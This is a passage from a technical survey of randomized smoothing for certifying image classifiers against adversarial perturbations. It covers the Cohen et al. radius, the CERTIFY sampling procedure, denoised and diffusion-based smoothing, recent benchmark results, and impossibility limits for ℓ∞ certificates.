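The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. Suppose the base classifier f misclassifies a small pocket of inputs that lies 0.01 from a photograph and contains one in a million of the photograph's noisy copies. An attacker can fool f by moving the photograph into the pocket. The same move has almost no effect on g, because the noisy copies of the moved photograph cover nearly the same inputs as before. Smoothing doesn't change f, however, so a certificate for g guarantees nothing to someone who deploys f by itself.

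Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee in its standard form. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that f returns class A on a noisy copy of x, and let p_B be an upper bound on the probability of any other single class, with p_A ≥ p_B. Then g returns A for every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

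The other classes together have probability at most 1 − p_A. If p_A is above 1/2, one can therefore set p_B = 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

This is the earlier formula for the distance to a flat boundary. Here it holds for any f, whatever its size, architecture or training.

### Why a half-space is the most fragile case

The proof for two classes works by finding the base classifier that would lose its majority soonest as the input moves. For a fixed shift δ, let S be the set of inputs that f assigns to class A. We know only that a noisy copy of x lands in S with probability at least p_A. We want to show that a noisy copy of x + δ lands in S with probability above 1/2.

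1. Moving the centre of the noise from x to x + δ multiplies the probability density at a point z by exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) ). This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.
2. Let H be the half-space of points that lie at most σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x in the direction of δ. The noise in any one direction is normal with standard deviation σ, so a noisy copy of x lands in H with probability exactly p_A.
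3. Compare S with H. Let a be the probability, under noise around x, of the points in S but outside H, and let b be the probability of the points in H but outside S. Since S has at least as much probability as H, a ≥ b.
4. On the boundary of H the density ratio has some value t. It is larger than t outside H and smaller inside. After the shift, the extra points of S therefore have probability at least ta, and the points that S lacks have probability at most tb. So S keeps at least as much probability as H does.
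5. The shifted centre is closer to the boundary of H by ‖δ‖₂, so a noisy copy of x + δ lands in H with probability Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ). This is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, if p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16. After a shift of 0.5 in any direction, class A still gets at least 90.8% of the vote.

The bound is tight because the half-space is a possible base classifier. It fits everything we know about f, and its smoothed version changes its prediction just beyond R. Certifying a larger radius would require more information about f than its class probabilities under noise. If f is linear, g is identical to f, and R is the true distance to the boundary.

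Lecuyer and colleagues proposed randomized smoothing under the name PixelDP and used it to train the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They derived their bound from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can change a published result. Li and colleagues then used information theory to derive a larger radius. According to Cohen and colleagues, the tight radius is much larger than Lecuyer's and moderately larger than Li's.

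*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives another proof. If p(x) is the probability of class A under Gaussian noise around x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ when x moves by δ. A proof from a grid of samples requires such a constant, and smoothing with Gaussian noise gives g one small enough that testing only the centre of a ball can certify the whole ball.

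### The CERTIFY algorithm

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, CERTIFY, works as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x with f, and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies, and count how many receive class A.
3. Compute the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit for p_A, with error probability α = 0.001.
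4. If this limit is above 1/2, return class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The guess needs its own sample because a class is more likely to win a vote when chance has inflated its count, so reusing those votes to estimate its probability would give too high a figure. A wrong guess does little harm because the algorithm will then almost always abstain after drawing the second sample.

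With σ = 0.5 the results look like this:

| Copies in class A, out of 100,000 | Lower limit for p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 1.15 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.12 |
| 50,400 | 0.4991 | abstain |

The first 1,000 dissenting votes reduce the certified radius by 0.76, more than the next 9,000 do, because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. A large radius therefore requires nearly all the votes to agree.

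Setting p_B = 1 − p_A also makes CERTIFY abstain in some cases where the full formula gives a positive radius. If class A gets 45% of the vote and the runner-up 5%, for example, that radius is 0.38. Voráček bounds the two probabilities separately and splits α between the bounds. On CIFAR-10 photographs with σ = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

### Why more draws extend the radius slowly

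Even when every copy agrees, the lower limit is only α^(1/n) after n draws. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Draws, all in class A | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.41 |

Ten times as many draws reduce the upper bound on the share of copies assigned a different class about tenfold. But the tail of the normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−z²/2), so z rises only a little, and the radius grows roughly like √(ln n). If a base classifier returned the same class for every input, the smoothed classifier would have an infinite radius, but CERTIFY would still return a radius of 2.41 after 10 million draws.

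Increasing σ is the more practical way to get a larger radius. Doubling σ doubles the radius if p_A stays the same, but p_A usually falls because the noise hides more of the image.

### What the remaining 0.1% means

A smoothing certificate is probabilistic only in its confidence level, unlike a bound on the violation rate. If the lower limit for p_A is correct, no perturbation within the radius changes g's prediction, even if an attacker chooses it with full knowledge of the network.

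The 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky draw of noise produces a limit above the true p_A, which may make the radius too large. An attacker cannot influence this noise if the tester draws it independently. As in any test of many regions, the errors add up, so certifying 50,000 images at α = 0.001 each can produce 50 false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues therefore call their results "approximate certified accuracy", and find that correcting for these errors makes a negligible difference when α is small.

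A deployed system also has to estimate g's answer from a finite number of random draws. Their prediction algorithm abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead, which keeps the probability of returning a class other than g(x) below α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A perturbation slightly shorter than R cannot change g's answer, but it may reduce the leading class to just over half the votes and make the system abstain.

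### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem covers any base classifier, but the radius is positive only if f recognises noisy images. A network trained on clean photographs has had no noisy examples to learn from. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 97, far greater than any radius CERTIFY could return. Cohen and colleagues therefore follow Lecuyer and colleagues in training f with Gaussian noise of the same σ that they use for smoothing.

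*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the smoothed version of a standard ImageNet network trained without noise provably withstood perturbations of length 0.5 on only 4% of images, compared with 52% for a network trained with noise.

Smoothing only requires the base classifier to be accurate on noisy copies of the input. Training with noise augmentation improves this accuracy but does little to protect the base classifier itself against attacks. The smoothed classifier can therefore have a large certified radius even when the base classifier is easy to attack.

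### The first ImageNet results

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one colour value across its full range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of that range each. The certified perturbations are much smaller than many changes that people would ignore, such as a slight change in brightness.

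The results also show that adding more noise lowers accuracy on unattacked images. At σ = 0.25, the best level for radius 0.5, the smoothed classifier got 67% of these images right. But 100,000 draws at that level cannot certify a radius above 0.95. For radius 1.0 the researchers used σ = 0.5, which lowered accuracy on unattacked images to 57%.

Certification took 110 seconds per image, so the evaluation used only 500 images, and sampling error alone could shift the 49% by about 4 percentage points. Other certification methods could not handle ImageNet, so the comparison with them used CIFAR-10. There, smoothing a small network certified more images than the strongest competing method at all but the smallest radii. However, the competing method's guarantees, unlike smoothing's, had no chance of error.

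### Attacking the vote during training

Salman and colleagues improved the certificates in 2019 by combining noise with adversarial training. Their method searches for inputs where the vote goes wrong. Running PGD against f alone made f harder to attack, but gave noticeably smaller certificates than their method.

Suppose F(x) is the probability that the network gives the correct class. For each training image, the search looks for a nearby x′ that maximises

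−ln( mean over noise η of F(x′ + η) )

Cohen and colleagues had earlier tried averaging the losses instead, maximising the mean of −ln F(x′ + η), but this was ineffective. Suppose nine of ten noisy copies have F = 0.9 and the tenth has F = 0.000001. The vote is safe, and the loss computed from the average F is only 0.21. But the average of the losses is 1.48, higher than the 1.39 that results when all ten copies have F = 0.25 and the vote is probably lost. An attack that maximises the average of the losses can therefore raise it through a single bad copy without changing the vote.

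The training step draws one to eight noise patterns per image, uses them to estimate the gradient of this loss, and runs PGD or a similar attack for several steps. It then adds the same noise patterns to the attacked image and trains f on the noisy copies. The attack provides no guarantee, but CERTIFY later measures the finished classifier, and the validity of its certificate does not depend on how f was trained.

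On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 43% to 58% at the same radius, and to 63% with extra data.

### Removing the noise first

Training a large network on noise takes a lot of computation and usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. Denoised smoothing keeps the existing classifier and puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of it:

f(x + η) = classifier( denoiser(x + η) )

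The denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier, so the theorem's proof needs no changes. Salman, Sun and their co-authors trained a denoiser for this purpose, and it raised the standard ImageNet network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The accuracy was 31% when they trained the denoiser without access to that network, using other classifiers as stand-ins. They applied the same approach to four commercial image-recognition services whose internals they could not see.

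The weak point was the quality of the denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced it with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths. Such a model expects inputs of the form

x_t = √α_t x + √(1 − α_t) η′

where η′ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 and α_t depends on the step t. Dividing by √α_t gives the original image plus noise with variance (1 − α_t)/α_t. The method therefore chooses the step at which this variance equals σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, and runs the denoiser once. For σ = 0.5 on the model's pixel scale, α_t is 0.8.

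Removing the noise in a single pass works better here than using the diffusion model's usual process of many small random steps. The longer process produces sharper pictures but tends to add false details, so the classifier may recognise an object that was never there. Training the model on many noise levels also helps. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, a classifier was right 72.3% of the time after a standard diffusion model had removed the noise, compared with 60.1% after a model trained only on that noise level.

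Without further training, the combination certified 71.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, while the best earlier result was 57%. Some of this gain comes from a better classifier trained on additional images. In a CIFAR-10 comparison using the same denoiser, a classifier trained with extra data certified 63.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 55.7% for one trained without it.

The advantage disappeared at large radii. At 3.0, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1% of images, while the best earlier method certified 23.4%. They suspect that when the noise is very strong, the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the original image. Their use of 10,000 draws on ImageNet, instead of the usual 100,000, probably contributes too. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3.0 with 10,000 draws allows at most 3 votes against the top class. With 100,000 draws it allows about 100, which is about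 three times as large a share of the votes.

### Results from 2025

Denoising can leave errors that mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use a form of adversarial training that searches for the most harmful noise instead of the most harmful change to the image. They start from random noise, take a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and train the classifier on the result.

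Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, merge the denoiser and classifier into one network. They train it to give similar internal representations to versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, then train it to classify images. Certifying an image with 100,000 draws takes 1 minute 41 seconds. A smaller version takes 6 seconds with 10,000 draws and certifies 62.6% of images at radius 0.5.

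Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose a noise level σ for each input, since some images tolerate much more noise than others. Picking the σ that gives the largest radius would invalidate the proof, because an attacker could alter the image so that the system picks a different σ, and the vote would then come from a different smoothed classifier. They prove that the certificate holds as long as σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, they treat the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooth that classifier too. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10 this takes about 60% more time than ordinary smoothing.

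The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. All rows except the last use the best noise level for each radius.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Adversarial training of the vote (Salman and colleagues) | 56% | 43% | 37% | 28% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
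| Single network (Lei and colleagues) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Denoiser and worst-noise training (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
| Noise level chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures at every radius, but they tested only 100 images. The standard error at 74% is about 4.4 percentage points, so their lead over the 71.1% of Carlini and colleagues could be chance. Their lead at radius 1.5 is too large to be chance. But the same classifier already reached 49% at that radius when they trained it on ordinary denoised images, without searching for the worst noise. The search accounts for at most the remaining 7 points, which is within the sampling error for 100 images.

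Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6% and 17.1% (4.8 and 7.0 percentage points) at radii 0.5 and 1.0 over the best earlier method that adapts the noise. In their tests, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images than their method at both radii (64.4% and 52.4%), but none at radius 2.0, because 10,000 draws at that noise level cannot certify a radius that large. Choosing the noise per image lets one system cover the whole range, though it certifies fewer images at each radius than a well-chosen fixed σ.

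Results from different studies are hard to compare because the base classifiers differ. Lei and colleagues reran the method of Carlini and colleagues with a smaller classifier and got 61.0% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%. The gap is wider for *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which averages the classifier's output over small extra perturbations after denoising. It reports 53.0% at radius 1.5, while the rerun reached at most 28.2%. Much of this difference may be because *DiffSmooth* aimed to improve classifiers that already had robust training, whereas the classifier in the rerun had only noise training.

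### Fewer draws, or none

Most certificates need fewer than 100,000 draws. To check whether g is robust at one preset radius r, the tester only has to decide whether p_A is above Φ(r/σ). For σ = 1 and r = 0.5 this threshold is 69.1%, and a few dozen draws are enough to show that an image with a p_A of 95% is above it. Voráček therefore uses confidence sequences, which let the tester stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear.

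In his most efficient version, a hypothetical gambler bets on whether the next noisy copy will receive class A. The gambler plays a separate game for each candidate value of p_A, with odds that are fair if that value is the true one. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 unit has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α units. The tester therefore rejects a candidate value when the gambler's total in that game reaches 1/α. The test ends once all the remaining values lie on one side of the threshold.

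The table shows the average number of draws per image on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. The comparison method, from Horváth and colleagues, tries sample sizes of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 in turn and divides α equally among them. Voráček ran the test on two networks trained in the same way.

| Radius | Network 1: fixed stages | Network 1: betting | Network 2: fixed stages | Network 2: betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
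| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 | 4,150 | 2,206 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 | 2,266 | 1,665 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 | 4,760 | 3,932 |

The reduction in samples relative to the staged method ranges from 17% to nearly fourfold, depending on how many images have a p_A close to the threshold. The average sample count is far below 100,000 in every case. But the method only tests whether one given radius can be certified, and finding the largest certifiable radius for each image still takes a large sample.

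*RRISE* (2026) is one of two proposals from 2026 that replace sampling at certification time with a prediction. It estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 draws each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It instead trains another network to predict the vote, then turns the predictions into radii using conformal calibration, a statistical correction based on held-out examples. This calibration usually guarantees a low error rate on average over inputs similar to the held-out ones, whereas CERTIFY's 0.1% bound applies to every input, however unusual.

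*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network around each input, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10 it gives certified accuracies of 84% to 86% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, where ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. These figures are not comparable with the ℓ2 results above. A radius calculated from an approximation is proven for the actual smoothed classifier only if it accounts for the approximation error.

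## Impossibility results: what smoothing cannot certify

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, but many attacks shift every pixel a little at once, which makes an ℓ∞ ball the natural region. Salman and colleagues convert one certificate into the other. A perturbation that shifts each of d coordinates by at most ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√d. If no perturbation shorter than R changes the smoothed classifier's answer, then no shift of less than R/√d per coordinate does either:

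ℓ∞ radius = R / √d

| Input | Coordinates d | ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | Same radius in brightness levels (out of 255) | ℓ2 radius needed to certify 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 by 28 grey image | 784 | 0.0179 | 4.6 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 0.0090 | 2.3 | 1.74 |
| 224 by 224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 12.2 |

Image files usually store brightness in whole levels, so an ℓ∞ radius of a third of a level covers no altered image file. The ℓ2 certificate from which this radius is derived is more useful, since it covers every image in which up to 16,256 of the 150,528 values differ from the original by one level.

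Certifying 8 levels for the large image would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. CERTIFY returns a radius of about 3.8σ when all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

### Other kinds of noise

In 2020 three groups showed that changing the noise distribution does not remove the √d loss for ℓ∞, as long as the certificate uses only the class probabilities under noise. Cohen and colleagues had suspected that other distributions would give similar guarantees for other distances. A different noise might seem a better match for ℓ∞ because Gaussian noise is spherical and an ℓ∞ ball is a cube.

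Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise whose coordinates are independent and share one symmetric, continuous distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Let p₁ ≥ 1/2 be the probability of the top class and p₂ that of the runner-up. The largest ℓ∞ radius that holds for every base classifier with these probabilities is at most

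σ / (2√2 √d) × ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ )

The proof constructs a base classifier that loses its majority quickly:

1. Place the input at the origin and let S be the sum of the d noise coordinates. Its variance is dσ², so S is typically around σ√d in size.
2. Let the base classifier return class 1 when the coordinates of its input add up to at most s₁, and class 2 when they add up to at least s₂. Choose s₁ and s₂ so that the classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the noise.
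3. Shift every coordinate by ε. The centre of the sum moves by dε, and class 2 overtakes class 1 once dε exceeds (s₁ + s₂)/2. No certificate can therefore allow an ε above (s₁ + s₂)/(2d).
4. Chebyshev's inequality limits how far a random variable strays from its mean, given its variance. It shows that s₁ ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p₁)) and s₂ ≤ σ√d/√(2p₂). Both grow only like √d, and dividing them by 2d gives the result.

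Random sampling misses violations because of the same cancellation, since independent noise moves the sum by about √d while an attacker moves it by d.

With two classes and p₁ = 0.99, the limit is 7.1σ/√d, and Gaussian noise certifies 2.3σ/√d. Other noise of this kind can therefore certify a radius at most 3 times as large, whatever the image size. Chebyshev's inequality becomes loose as p₁ approaches 1. For the family that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper limit, which is 3.3 times the Gaussian radius at p₁ = 0.9999.

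Uniform noise in a cube with sides 2b does far worse, even though the cube has the same shape as an ℓ∞ ball. The radius it certifies is at most 2b/d, even if the base classifier gives every noisy copy the same label. Shifting the cube by ε along every coordinate leaves only a share (1 − ε/(2b))^d of its volume inside the original. The base classifier can return one class on the part that only the original covers and another on the part that only the shifted cube covers. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a 224 by 224 colour image, the limit is about 0.003 brightness levels.

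Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independent coordinates. Suppose that some noise guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier whenever the top two class probabilities differ by more than δ. Then the noise around x and the noise around any x + v in the ball must have a total variation distance of at most δ, because otherwise a base classifier could exploit an event that tells them apart. Hiding every such shift takes a lot of noise:

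average variance per coordinate ≥ ε² d (1 − δ) / (800 δ²)

Blum and colleagues also prove that the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels, so a scheme cannot confine the noise to a few pixels. For 8 levels, δ = 0.5 and a 224 by 224 colour image, the formula requires a standard deviation of at least 0.61, while Gaussian noise needs about 18 for the same guarantee. The formula's constant therefore probably makes the bound far too low, but both standard deviations grow like √d.

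A large amount of noise is only indirect evidence against smoothing, as Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, point out. Their own theorem includes accuracy. They allow any scheme that assigns a noise distribution to each input, even one that varies arbitrarily between inputs, and impose two conditions:

- if a class has probability at least 1/2 + s under the noise at x, it keeps at least 1/2 at every point within ε of x;
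- for any two points at least 1 apart, some base classifier has class probabilities that differ by at least ℓ between them.

The accuracy condition is very weak, since it only requires smoothing to keep distant inputs distinguishable. Even so, if s/ℓ is below a fixed constant, the ℓ∞ radius ε can be at most a constant times 1/√d. The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to distributions and shows that no such map can represent ℓ∞ distances without distorting some of them by about √d. Yang and colleagues leave the constants unspecified, so the theorem shows how fast the bound on ε shrinks as d grows but can't give its value for a particular image.

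For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the same theorem allows the radius to stay constant as d grows, but not to increase. The choice of noise can still matter within that limit. At an ℓ1 radius of 4, Yang and colleagues certified 25% of ImageNet photographs with uniform noise, compared with 14% for an earlier method with Laplace noise.

### More information than class probabilities

These limits apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier with the given probabilities, including the worst one. For Gaussian noise, the worst one is a half-space, and a trained network may be very different from that. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) attribute the limits to certificates that ignore the curvature of the decision boundary. In their example, the network is wrong only inside a cone whose tip is at the input, and the smoothing noise is uniform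 in an ℓ2 ball. As the cone's angle shrinks to zero, the smoothed classifier becomes perfectly robust, but in high dimensions the usual certificate can guarantee almost nothing.

They also give a test for whether the usual certificate can be improved for a trained network. With uniform noise, if the certificate is the best possible at an input, the probability of the top class must fall as the noise ball grows. On CIFAR-10, this probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images when they increased the ball's radius by 0.05, so a better certificate exists for those images.

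Ettedgui and colleagues propose querying the base network under several noise distributions while smoothing with only one of them. The extra queries don't affect accuracy, and with enough distributions the certificate comes as close as desired to the true radius. But the number of distributions required in the general proof grows exponentially with d.

A single extra distribution can be enough under a strong assumption. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, use noise whose length varies widely, instead of staying close to σ√d, and sample separately from its shorter part. Suppose that the base classifier makes essentially no errors among a fixed share of the shortest Gaussian noise vectors. Then for large enough d they can certify an ℓ2 radius of at least

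0.02 σ √d

If d is large enough for the theorem to apply, this radius is 7.8σ for a 224 by 224 colour image, about twice the largest radius that CERTIFY can return from 100,000 draws. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as d grows. For a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives only 1.1σ, less than ordinary smoothing certifies at p_A = 0.99.

No finite sample can confirm the assumption that the inner noise causes no errors. If the assumption is false, the certificate remains valid because it uses confidence limits for both sampled probabilities, but the radius need not grow like √d. In experiments with 100,000 draws, double sampling certified larger radii than ordinary smoothing. The predicted growth with dimension appeared with 200,000 to 800,000 draws.

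Other methods use the gradient of the smoothed probability. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, report that this gives significantly larger certified regions, but Li and colleagues found that it gained little in practice and needed many samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new radius from a Lipschitz constant of the base classifier. That constant needs its own proof, so this version of smoothing doesn't work for a network about which nothing is known. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, object that most of these methods add computation to a method that already needs a lot.

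### Smoothing two halves of an image

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split an image into two smaller ones by taking alternate pixels, classify noisy copies of each with a separate network, and add the two sets of class probabilities. Let p and q be lower limits for the probability of the leading class in each half. An attack of length a on one half and b on the other reduces these to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − a/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − b/σ). Their sum stays above 1 as long as a + b is less than σ(Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q)). Since a + b is at most √2 times the length of the whole attack, the certified ℓ2 radius is

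R = (σ/√2) ( Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q) )

With p = q = 0.99, R is 3.3σ, compared with 2.3σ for ordinary smoothing at the same probability, but each network receives only half of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so the loss of information may be small, and Xia and colleagues report gains in accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The dual smoothing paper describes the method's benefit as a slower decline of the certified radius with dimension. Its argument starts from an upper limit on the ordinary ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 1/√d, and replaces that factor with 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of coordinates in the two halves. For equal halves, the new factor still falls like 1/√d. The limit also contains the typical length of the noise, which grows like σ√d, so at a fixed σ the two factors cancel and the ℓ2 limit doesn't fall with dimension. The plot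 that shows a steep decline uses σ = 1/√d. Dual smoothing therefore improves the radius by a factor of √2 at equal probabilities, and the conversion to ℓ∞ still divides it by √d.

### Noise that varies with the input

A larger σ suits some images better than others, but varying σ with the input also causes a problem in high dimensions. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) study how much σ can differ between an input and a nearby point while the certificate still covers that point. The length of the noise stays close to σ√d, so when d is large, even slightly different values of σ produce noise vectors of clearly different lengths. A base classifier could return one class for short noise and another for long noise, and the vote would change even though the input had hardly moved. The worst-case region is then a ball or its complement instead of a half-space.

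The table covers the case where σ is smaller at the nearby point than at the original input. It gives the lowest ratio of the smaller σ to the larger at which the theorem does not rule out a certificate. Below that ratio, no certificate based only on the class probability can cover the nearby point, however close it is to the input.

| Data | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
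| Handwritten digits | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (256 by 256) | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

For an ImageNet photograph, σ can vary by no more than about half a percent, and extending the guarantee to a point some distance away requires σ to match even more closely. Súkeník and colleagues found that most earlier methods with varying noise ignored this limit, so their guarantees were invalid. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns of the same error in more recent methods, which vary the noise even though the proof requires the same distribution at x and at x + δ.

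Sun and colleagues avoid the problem because their σ is constant within the certified ball and can change sharply only outside it. Earlier methods with a locally constant σ stored regions as they processed test inputs, so an answer could depend on which inputs came before. The newer method doesn't need to store regions, but its guarantee is still an ℓ2 radius.

### Covering a hyper-rectangle

A smoothing certificate covers a ball around one input, but a property can cover a hyper-rectangle, as property 2 of the collision-avoidance networks does, for example. If the five readings are rescaled so that every side has length 1, a grid of 5⁵ = 3,125 ℓ2 balls of radius 0.25 covers the region, because each ball contains a cube with sides of 0.2. At 100,000 draws per ball, this takes about 310 million evaluations, which is feasible for a small network. With σ = 0.1, certifying this radius requires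 at least 99.4% of the noisy copies at every grid point to satisfy the property.

Balls cannot feasibly cover the input space of 784 pixels that each range from 0 to 1. This space is a cube of volume 1, and a ball of radius 1 has a volume of about 10⁻⁶⁵³, so covering the cube takes at least 10⁶⁵³ balls.

Noisy copies of an input near the edge of a hyper-rectangle can also fall outside it, where a reading may make no sense, such as a negative speed. Resetting such a reading to the nearest bound keeps the guarantee valid, because one can treat that step as part of the base classifier. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that discarding such copies instead keeps the usual radius valid for votes among the remaining copies if the set of allowed inputs is convex, as a hyper-rectangle is.

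It can fail for other sets. In one example, a classifier with a single input variable discards every noisy copy that it classifies with 90% confidence or less, so the remaining copies lie in two separate half-lines.

Here σ is 1 and the input is −0.1. Of the copies that remain, 57.6% are assigned the same class, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because the predicted class changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Dividing each class's count by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, gives the correct radius of exactly 0.1.

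*Position* (2025) notes that smoothing certifies the smoothed function, so even a complete covering would verify only that function. For property 2, this verification helps only if the aircraft runs the smoothed function and evaluates the network many times per decision.

The certificate does bound averages for the original network. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing in general as certifying the expectation of a bounded function when a perturbation shifts the noise distribution. If the function equals 1 when the property fails and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the violation rate. If at least 99.77% of the noisy copies of x satisfy the property, the violation rate is at most 1% under the same noise centred anywhere within σ/2 of x. This bound would be directly useful if a sensor's real errors were Gaussian with the same σ.

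### Median smoothing for numerical outputs

Many networks return numbers instead of classes, and averaging their outputs under noise gives weak certificates. Suppose outputs can range from 0 to 1,000, and 99% of noisy copies of an input give 10 while 1% give 1,000. The mean is 19.9. For an attack of length σ, the smoothing theorem guarantees only that the mean stays between about 1 and 146, because the attack might make the extreme outputs much more common. If the outputs have no known limits, the theorem gives no bound on the mean.

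Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, replace the mean with the median. For any threshold t, the question whether the output is at most t has a yes-or-no answer, so the smoothing theorem limits how much the probability of "yes" can change. Applying this to every threshold bounds the percentiles. Write h_p(x) for the value that a share p of the outputs under noise around x do not exceed. For every perturbation δ shorter than ε,

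h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x)

where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). For the median, p is 0.5. With ε = σ, the new median must lie between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles of the original outputs. In the example both are 10, so no attack of that length can move the median.

The percentiles have to be estimated from a sample. Chiang and colleagues sort the sampled outputs and use the binomial distribution to choose one that very likely lies beyond the percentile they need. With 1,000 draws, roughly the 877th smallest output is an upper limit for the 84.1st percentile at 99.9% confidence.

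For property 2, this applies to the violation score s. If the upper limit is −50, the median score stays at or below −50 for every attack shorter than σ. A vote on whether the property holds would certify the same radius from the same percentile, but would not show the size of the margin.

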